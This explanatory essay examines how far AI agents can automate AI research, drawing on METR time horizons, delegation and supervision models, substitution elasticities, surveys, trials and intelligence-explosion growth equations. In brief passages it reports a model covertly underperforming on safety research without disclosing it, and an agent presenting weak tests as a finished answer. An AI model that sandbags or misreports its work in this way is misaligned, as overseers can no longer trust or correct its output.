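METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is the best-known measure of how long a task agents can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

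Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length, t. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the agent's chance of success, h is its time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

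An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

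The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) found that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. However, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

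By early 2026 the best agents failed few of the tasks used to test them. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR did not have people complete the new tasks, so most of the human times are estimates, and the one-week figure is much rougher than o3's 110 minutes.

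### A constant chance of failure

A 50% chance of success is not much use to someone who needs the work done. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at other success rates in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). As Tadepalli describes the model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every unit of a task's human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive element with a half-life of h:

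$$p=2^{-t/h}$$

An agent succeeds 80% of the time when t/h = log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. An agent that could do a week-long task half the time could do a 35-minute task with 99% reliability.

Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, which is shorter than this model predicts. Agents fail at short tasks more often than they would if their failure rate were constant.

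OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish delegated tasks unaided allow a test on longer tasks. The typical task is perhaps three hours long in the two-to-four-hour group and six hours long in the four-to-eight-hour group. If the failure rate per hour of work is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so October's 46% success rate at three hours implies 21% at six. METR's fitted curve falls more slowly. If the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.7 to 2.

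| | 2–4 hours, observed | 4–8 hours, constant failure rate | 4–8 hours, METR's curve | 4–8 hours, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13–15% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 30–33% | 35% |

METR's curve fits the results much better in both months. This is a little surprising and may be partly luck, because the curve's slope comes from older agents on different tasks. But the constant-failure model clearly predicts too low a success rate on the longer tasks.

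One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose OpenAI's agents also always succeed at a third of their tasks, whatever the length, and have a constant failure rate per hour of task length on the others. To average 46% at three hours, they must succeed at 19% of the others. At six hours, that falls below 4%, but the overall rate is still 36%, almost exactly what OpenAI observed.

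Selective delegation would have a similar effect. A researcher may give an agent almost any three-hour task, but may only give it a six-hour task that looks suitable.

OpenAI's groups are also based on estimates of human effort, as EconoTimes notes. If some tasks in the longer group would actually take three hours, the measured gap between the two success rates will be too small.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the constant-failure model ignores. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating the same failed action in 12 out of 31, while o1, a later model, had done so in 2 out of 32. OpenAI's data can't show whether agents are recovering from errors or researchers are just picking suitable tasks. Agents should also do well on long tasks that nobody has yet given them if the first explanation is right, but probably won't if the second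 is.

### When delegation saves time

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, checking the agent's attempt takes v hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. The expected human time is

$$v+(1-p)T$$

If a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the agent succeeds at October's 46% rate, delegating reduces the expected human time from 3 hours to 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The half-hour is invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

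| Agent's success rate | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |
| 100% | 0.5 hours | 83% |

Doubling the agent's success rate from 23% to 46% more than quadruples the time saved, because at 23% checking takes up most of the time the agent would save. Even a perfect agent can't save more than 83% of human working time if someone still has to check its work.

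Delegation saves time only if the agent's success rate, p, is greater than v/T, the time to check the task as a fraction of the time to do it. For a half-hour check on a three-hour task, the threshold is about 17%. But some research is nearly as hard to check as to do. If checking took an hour and a half, delegating at a 46% success rate would take an average of 3.1 hours of a person's time, slightly more than doing the task by hand. A company could therefore keep people on a task that agents do quite well, simply because checking the agents' work takes too long.

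The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the agent gets only one attempt. If a failed attempt still saved the researcher half the work, the expected time would drop from 2.1 hours to 1.3. Retrying could save even more. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, checking new attempts until one was right would take 0.5/0.46 hours on average, or about 1.1. But GPT-5's results suggest that attempts are far from independent. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds at 46% of tasks and never succeeds at the rest, each retry after a failure only adds another half-hour of checking.

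Dividing the work can also help. With a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks would need an average of 4.7 attempts to complete a six-hour one. If a researcher splits the task into two halves and checks the first before the agent starts the second, the agent needs about 4.3 attempts in total, each half as long. Splitting it into six one-hour pieces would take 7.8 attempts, so the researcher would have to do many more checks, although each should be quicker. The best size for a piece depends on how much of the checking time is fixed, such as the time needed to remember what the experiment was for.

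All of this assumes that checking catches every error. Suppose the reviewer in the first example misses one failed attempt in ten. The reviewer then accepts a flawed result on about 5% of all tasks. Because the agent fails so often, these flawed results make up more than a tenth of its accepted work. If a project relied on ten accepted results, the chance that all ten were sound would be about a third.

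Missed errors also make delegation look better than it is. The researcher's expected time falls slightly, from 2.1 hours to just under 2, because nobody redoes the flawed work. The harm comes later, perhaps when a company bases a large training run on a faulty comparison. If people made no errors, delegation would stop saving time overall once each missed error wasted more than about 19 hours. People do make errors, so the true break-even point is higher, but a failed training run could easily waste more time than that.

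Reviewers can't rely on agents to point out their own poor work either. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### One researcher, several agents

In Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg's knowledge hierarchy, a version of a standard economic model of organisations, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve up to a manager. The manager's time is limited, so the number of workers each manager can supervise depends on how many problems they pass up and how long each takes to resolve. More knowledgeable workers ask for less help, so a manager can supervise more of them.

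A researcher supervising agents is in a similar position. Suppose each agent attempts four tasks a day, and the researcher has eight hours a day and needs an hour to sort out each failure and half an hour to check a result. The number of agents the researcher can supervise then depends on whether the agents can detect their own failures.

| Agents' success rate | Agents report every failure | Researcher must check every result |
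|---|---|---|
| 46% | 3.7 agents | 1.9 agents |
| 79% | 9.5 agents | 2.8 agents |
| 100% | No limit | 4 agents |

If agents reliably report failures, better agents let one researcher supervise a much larger team of agents. Otherwise, the gains are small, because the researcher soon spends most of the day checking work that turns out to be fine. Many of OpenAI's researchers already run four or more agents at once, but we can't tell from that alone how carefully they check the output.

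Agents don't seem very good at detecting their own failures. One agent in the shadow evaluations presented a few weak tests of its alarm as an answer. So a company might gain more from an agent that detects its mistakes than from one that makes slightly fewer.

The comparison with a human hierarchy is also imperfect because agents' abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty. In the standard model, problems have a single order of difficulty, so a manager can solve everything a worker can and more. But an agent may give a researcher a problem that is trivial for a person, or an answer to review that no person could have found.

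*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) cites a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs that adds AI to a knowledge hierarchy. In their model, basic AI makes firms smaller and advanced AI makes them larger. In Fourie's own model of a laboratory, research teams can do the opposite, growing at first and then shrinking as AI improves.

In Fourie's model, a leader supplies judgement, and team members and AI carry out the work. Cheaper AI creates jobs by letting the laboratory take on more work, but it also takes over some of the team members' tasks. In the main example, AI costs a tenth as much as a team member, and the leader's judgement is important enough that doubling the amount of work raises output by only about 50%. The number of team members then grows until AI does 93% of the tasks, so the team never shrinks if more than about 7% of tasks always need a person.

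The peak comes so late because the laboratory grows so much. By then it is doing 88 times as much work as before, with 6.5 times as many members and the same leader. This assumes that more work always produces more output, however thinly the leader's attention is spread, which seems doubtful if every result needs checking. In the supervision example above, a researcher who checks everything can't manage more than four agents, however cheap they are. A limit like this could stop the expansion long before AI did 93% of the tasks.

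Fourie followed 2,279 lead scientists through December 2025 and detected no effect of AI on their team size. This is weak evidence against the model, because coding agents had only just begun to spread among researchers.

### From task length to the automated share

Task length also gives a way to estimate α, the automated share of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that an agent can do every task up to its time horizon, h, and none beyond it, so α is the share of research hours spent on tasks shorter than h. Someone who knows how research time is divided between short and long tasks can then calculate α from h.

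For long tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, the pattern economists often use for large incomes. The human-only share then falls as a power of the horizon:

$$1-\alpha=c\,h^{-k}$$

Here c is a constant and k is the tail index, which is higher when very long tasks account for less of the work. Tadepalli estimates k = 1.31 from METR's tasks. Doubling the horizon multiplies the human-only share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, agents would take over about 92% of the human-only work within a year.

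The estimate of k is based on very little data. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. If Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling automates only 30% of what remains. Data on programmers working on their own projects give a k of 1.87, or 73% per doubling. But the programmers were supposed to submit only tasks of up to two hours, which would make long tasks look rarer than they are.

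Tadepalli uses this method only to estimate how fast the automated share is growing. Using it to estimate the current share gives an implausibly high answer. In Tadepalli's sample, 74% of working hours go to tasks longer than four hours. If the share of hours in longer tasks falls as the formula predicts, tasks longer than a 40-hour week account for only about 4%. Agents with a week-long horizon could then already do 96% of research, or 78% even with k = 0.52. By comparison, Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its research work.

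Slow adoption may explain some of this gap. Part of it also comes from counting a task as automated when an agent succeeds only half the time. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent with a week-long 50% horizon is 80% reliable only on tasks of up to eight hours. These tasks make up 63% of the hours in the sample, which is still far more than a quarter, so METR's tasks probably differ from real research in ways that length doesn't capture.

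### How well METR's tasks represent research

A benchmark needs tasks that a program can score, which rules out much of what researchers do. METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as changing conditions and limited resources. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than eight. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues found no sign that agents were improving more slowly on messier tasks, but they only compared tasks tidy enough to be in the set.

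*Benchmarking Real Work* likewise criticizes such benchmarks for containing too few tasks that are hard to grade, which may exaggerate how well agents do long work. Horizons also vary by field. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. AI research doesn't depend much on using a computer by sight, but it may well depend on other skills that the benchmark tasks leave out.

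METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

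*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and about 9 minutes on Google's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff delegate are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the feasible ones, which it can do only if the tasks are shorter. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, this alone cuts the 80% horizon to just over a quarter of its length. Naam acknowledges that critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks.

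The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of about three hours implies a horizon of roughly 2.7 hours, about a fifteenth of a working week. Much of that gap could arise because the two organisations time different people. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a week's work for a newcomer would take someone who knows the project two to eight hours.

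This would fit OpenAI's figure if its estimates assume a researcher who already knows the work. The ratio comes from only a handful of tasks, though, and OpenAI's staff use a mix of agents. If the ratio holds more widely, researchers stay ahead partly because they know their own project, such as which experiments have failed and why. Companies could give agents more of that knowledge by writing it down, without waiting for a better model.

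## How far agents replace researchers, and what the data can show

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily agents can replace researchers. AI companies now publish a lot of data on how much their staff use agents, but σ is hard to estimate from this data because usage also depends on what agents can do and what they cost.

### Why spending does not reveal σ

In the task-based model, a company gets the most research for its money when an extra dollar adds as much whether it goes to agents or to people. Applying this to the capacity formula gives the company's spending on agents relative to its spending on people:

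$$\frac{\text{spending on agents}}{\text{spending on people}}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,p^{\,1-\sigma}$$

Here p is the relative price of agents, the cost of getting one researcher's worth of work from agents divided by the cost of a researcher. The formula applies when p is below 1, since otherwise people would be the cheaper choice for every task.

We can't easily estimate σ, because we observe only one ratio and have three unknowns (σ, α and p). The value of α changes with every new model, and p is hard to observe. If α were constant, σ would be easy to infer from the data, because as agents got cheaper, their share of spending would fall if σ were below 1 and rise if it were above 1.

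### OpenAI's spending on agents

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used just over $600 of agent time a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. By October, the median was $2,400. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar growth rate in the company's earlier data. EconoTimes reports that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October, up from a little over $7,000 in August.

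METR valued speedrun contestants' time at $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the median researcher's agents went from costing half as much as a person to costing twice as much in two months. OpenAI's researchers probably cost a good deal more, which would lower both ratios, but the ratio would still have roughly quadrupled.

If σ is below 1 and α is fixed, agents' share of spending should have fallen as they became cheaper. It rose, so at least one part of that description is wrong, but many different changes could have produced the rise. Each row of this table changes one thing and holds the rest constant.

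| Possible cause | Change that would quadruple the spending ratio |
|---|---|
| Larger automated share | α rises from 25% to 57% |
| Easier substitution | σ rises from 0.5 to 1.1, with agents at a tenth of a researcher's cost |
| Cheaper agents, if σ = 2 | p falls by three-quarters |
| Dearer agents, if σ = 0.5 | p rises sixteenfold |

Anthropic's data make it less implausible that α jumped from 25% to 57% in two months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If we treat that share as α, then α/(1 − α) grew at least 35-fold in six months, or about 3.3-fold every two months. That rate could explain most of the rise in OpenAI's spending. This comparison between two companies is rough and sensitive to the tiny February figure, and Claude supplied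 some of the ratings behind Anthropic's index.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers also suggest that agents are taking on new kinds of work. The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over agents in coming up with ideas.

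But some of the rise probably reflects more expensive agents. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, and The Rundown AI gives a later average of 5.7 per researcher. If the median researcher's agent running time grew at the same rate, the extra time explains only a 1.8-fold increase, and the list-price value of each hour must have risen about 2.2-fold. OpenAI's possible reasons for the growth include shifts to more expensive models, more activity, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

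The price p is for a researcher's worth of work, so it can be low even when the model's hourly price is high. If a new model costs twice as much per hour but does three times as much work, p falls by a third. List prices also include whatever margin OpenAI charges its customers, so they don't show what the agents cost the company.

Waste could also account for part of the growth. The formula assumes that the company stops adding agents when another dollar would do more good elsewhere. A researcher whose team doesn't pay for agents may keep launching them long after that point. At $150 an hour, $23,000 would pay 19 people for an eight-hour day. Some heavy users may get that much work from their agents each day, but the spending figure doesn't show whether they do.

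The formula also assumes that the company has finished adjusting. OpenAI's staff may still be learning to use agents that could already do the work in the summer, in which case spending would rise even if α, σ and p stayed constant.

To measure σ properly, we would need agents to become scarcer or more expensive for a reason unrelated to their ability. OpenAI has described a similar event involving computing power for different models, rather than agents and researchers. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills, the company restricted where the model could run. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that an increase for other models offset about 85% of the loss. Researchers found it easy to move chips from one model to another. The data show where the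 chips went, but not whether the replacement research was as useful. To test agents in a similar way, a company could limit access for randomly chosen teams and compare their research output with that of teams with full access.

### What researchers would give up

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep access to frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

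The headcount answer implies that a team of 60 with agents does as much as a team of 100 without them. If output is proportional to staff, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With diminishing returns the multiplier is smaller, because losing 40% of the staff reduces output by less than 40%. If output grows with the square root of staff, for example, the multiplier is 1/√0.6, or about 1.29. It would also be smaller if respondents imagined losing their least productive colleagues. If that 40% of the team produced 20% of the output, a multiplier of 1.25 would make up for their absence.

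The answer about computing power is a useful check. On its own it implies a multiplier of 1.43 if output is proportional to computing power. But output can't be proportional to both staff and computing power unless doubling the two together quadruples research. If doubling both only doubles research, we can write output as staff to the power b times computing power to the power 1 − b. The two answers then agree when

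$$0.6^{-b}=0.7^{-(1-b)}$$

This gives b ≈ 0.41 and a multiplier of about 1.23. So the same survey could mean that agents raise a team's output by two-thirds or by less than a quarter, depending on what else research needs.

The survey doesn't identify σ either. In the task-based model, the headcount answer is correct in each of these cases:

| How agents and people combine | What would make the headcount answer correct |
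|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0), unlimited agents | Agents can do 40% of tasks |
| σ = 0.5, unlimited agents | Agents can do about 23% of tasks |
| Interchangeable | The agents do as much work as 40% of the original team |

The effect of doubling the company's agent labour differs greatly between these cases. If agents are already unlimited, doubling them adds nothing. If agents and people are interchangeable, a full team of 100 with its agents does the work of 140 people, and doubling the agents raises that to 180. OpenAI could tell the cases apart by asking how much a team would give up for twice as many agents.

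Three months is also short enough that a team can cope without many of its members by postponing slow projects or the training of new colleagues, but the losses from those delays would grow over a year. And the question was hypothetical, so no team actually had to work without those members.

### The controlled trials

Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that 16 experienced developers did in their own projects. The developers took longer with AI than without it, yet they overestimated how much time it saved them by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown is out of date, because those tools could do much less unaided than today's agents. But the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with surveys like OpenAI's.

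METR ran a second trial with tools from late 2025. But when it reviewed the evidence in July 2026, it relied on self-reported gains and said that accurate experiments of this kind are very difficult to run.

Better AI makes it harder to maintain a comparison group that works without it. A developer who gets a lot of help from agents has a strong reason to refuse a trial that might take them away, or to hold back the tasks where agents help most. Suppose AI triples a developer's speed on half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer enters only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no effect. Trials also become more expensive, because someone has to do tasks without AI, and those tasks take far longer than they would with it.

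Choosing the tasks is a subtler problem, because people do different things when AI makes some tasks quicker, but a trial needs one list for both conditions. If developers list what they would do without AI, the trial misses the new work that AI makes worthwhile, whereas a list of what they would do with AI leads the trial to count hours saved on work they would never have done by hand. METR thinks its own trials probably fell in between, which makes the results hard to interpret.

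### Why speed and value differ

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made the work three times as fast. For three questions about value, the median multipliers were between 1.4 and 2.

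Both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, they spend all 40 hours on experiments that produce one unit of value per hour, or 40 units in total. AI doesn't speed up the experiments, but it cuts the time to build a set of data dashboards from 100 hours to 10. The dashboards are worth 15 units, so building them is now a better use of 10 hours than running experiments, which would produce 10. The researcher builds the dashboards and spends the other 30 hours on experiments, producing 45 units. The same work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher is working more than three times as fast, but the value of a week's work has risen by only 12.5%.

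Speed gains can also understate AI's value, since a question about time saved may miss valuable work that researchers couldn't do before. METR still expects speed to overstate value in most cases. It suspects that surveyed Anthropic staff were thinking about speed on their current tasks, which would inflate figures such as the fourfold gain they reported with Mythos Preview.

Estimates by AI judges have the same weakness. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need for each change that 41 core contributors made to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls these estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

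One of METR's value questions is almost directly about replacement. Respondents estimated how many copies of themselves working without AI a team would have to hire to replace them working with AI. METR expected these estimates to be higher than estimates of how many months the same work would take one person, because splitting work between people is inefficient. They weren't clearly higher, so respondents may not have thought through the difference between the two questions.

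OpenAI's implied 1.67 is within METR's range of 1.4 to 2, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both numbers come from people judging their own work. Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

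The sample was also far from random, and about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The growth in respondents' estimates may still be more reliable than the estimates themselves. They put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Someone who always exaggerates by the same proportion would still get the growth right, but how people feel about AI now probably affects their memories of the previous year.

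Agents could produce a gain of this size without being able to replace any researcher. They might do half of a researcher's tasks but be useless without the researcher, or they might work alone on easy projects.

### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs labour, and it also needs computing power to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing power and research labour can replace each other. Their data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

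Their method uses the same logic as the spending formula. If wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company should use more computing power per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right)=\sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)+\text{constant}$$

Here K is research computing power, H is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour in this period, which removes the problem of a changing α. They estimated σ at 2.58, so halving the relative price of computing power would raise the amount used per employee about sixfold. On this reading, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, and a team short of chips could compensate by thinking more carefully about which experiments to run.

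But frontier models grew much larger over the same decade, and a company may not learn much about a large model from a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version, which counts how many frontier-scale training runs the research budget could cover. The price of such a run rose faster than wages because the models kept getting bigger. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research needs experiments and labour in fixed proportions.

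The choice of data changes the numbers, though experiments and labour remain complements throughout:

| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the other estimates in its column are above it. Although 0.89 isn't clearly different from 1 statistically, the finding that computing power and labour are substitutes seems to depend on how one measures prices.

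The case for complements rests on even weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of the ratio between OpenAI's research and training budgets in 2024, and assumed the same ratio of one to three for every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit is weak evidence that the equation is right. The staff numbers include people outside research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements.

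Neither estimate can settle the matter, so it is more useful to ask which kind of experiment researchers need. If they can learn enough from runs at a thousandth of full scale, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. As long as that ratio stays constant, it doesn't affect σ. But if agents got better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Such predictions would probably be difficult, since there is evidence that many of the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

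### Two kinds of substitution

In Whitfill and Wu's model of the future, σ describes whether research labour, human or artificial, can make up for a lack of experiments. It doesn't measure how well agents replace people, since the model already treats AI as a perfect substitute for human researchers. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 between agents and people and leaves experiments out.

Either kind of substitution can be easy while the other is hard. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, and each researcher needs ten experiments a month to be useful. If the company adds 900 agents that are perfectly interchangeable with its researchers, research doesn't increase, because the company can still run only 1,000 experiments a month.

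In this example the company could also dismiss all 100 researchers and lose nothing, so a shortage of experiments can't by itself explain why AI companies still employ people. That shortage makes additional people and additional agents less valuable, whereas a shortage of human skills makes people more valuable as agents multiply. The two bottlenecks can look identical in data on total progress, because adding agents achieves little in both cases, but they should differ in how much the company is willing to pay for another researcher.

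Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, experimental compute and the compute that runs agents as separate possible bottlenecks. In practice, the two uses of compute can compete, because chips running agents aren't available for experiments. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as others ease. Its president, Greg Brockman, goes further, calling scarce computing power the binding constraint on what AI companies can deliver, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). His claim covers serving customers as well as research, and it comes from someone arguing for very large investments in chips.

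A company that can run only a limited number of experiments could still have a reason to employ people if they choose better experiments than agents do. Suppose agents propose 10,000 experiments a month, but the company has enough chips to run only 1,000. If 1% of the experiments agents would choose lead to an improvement, compared with 2% of those people would choose, having people choose raises the monthly total from 10 improvements to 20. Adding more agents would only lengthen the list of proposals. But once agents could choose as well as people do, the shortage of chips would no longer be a reason to keep people.

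## Whether AI progress can speed itself up while people are still needed

When agents help with AI research, each improvement in AI adds to the research effort behind the next one. But the next improvement is usually harder to find. If the extra effort more than makes up for the extra difficulty, progress could keep speeding up even if a company added no chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it would follow once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. In recent models of AI progress, it can happen without full automation, which doesn't guarantee it either.

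### How research effort becomes progress

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ is how fast A rises, R is research capacity, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated effort. If λ = 0.5, doubling research capacity makes progress only 41% faster, because many researchers try the same things. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect on the growth rate:

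$$g_A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If research capacity stays constant, growth slows as technology advances. In Jones's theory, a growing population supplies more and more researchers, which keeps growth going.

With AI, better technology can supply more research labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the simplest case, in which agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the agents' efficiency doubles agent labour, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A to the power λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β.

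For example, if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23%, so the next doubling takes 19% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 5.3 years. If the two values were swapped, each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely good. The equation has to stop holding at some point, and one likely reason is the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. In the example, every doubling after the thirteenth would take less than a month, which may be too short to train and test a new model. Ord shows that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. But this limit could take effect late, since efficiency would already have risen about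 4,000-fold by the thirteenth doubling.

### Two conditions for an acceleration

People have no role in that simple case. Tadepalli puts them back by assuming that better technology affects research in two ways. It makes agents more efficient at tasks they can already do, so agent labour X grows in proportion to A to the power η. It also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do:

$$1-\alpha=A^{-\mu}$$

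If η and μ are both 1, each doubling of A doubles agent labour and halves the human-only share.

As in the task-based model, research capacity can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, or the ceiling set by the human-only tasks. Both limits have to keep rising fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives two conditions, one for efficiency and one for capability:

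$$r_E=\frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}>1$$

Tadepalli calls r_E the efficiency returns and r_C the capability returns. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

To see why a company needs both, suppose it starts with equal amounts of human and agent labour (L = X = 1), agents can do half of all tasks, and σ = 0.5. The table shows research capacity if each doubling of A doubles agent labour, halves the human-only share, or does both.

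| Doublings of A | Agents only get more efficient | Agents only learn new tasks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2 | 1,025 |

If agents only get more efficient, capacity soon approaches the ceiling of 4, because people still have to do half of the tasks. If agents only learn new tasks, capacity doesn't rise at all, because the company can only spread the same amount of agent labour over more tasks.

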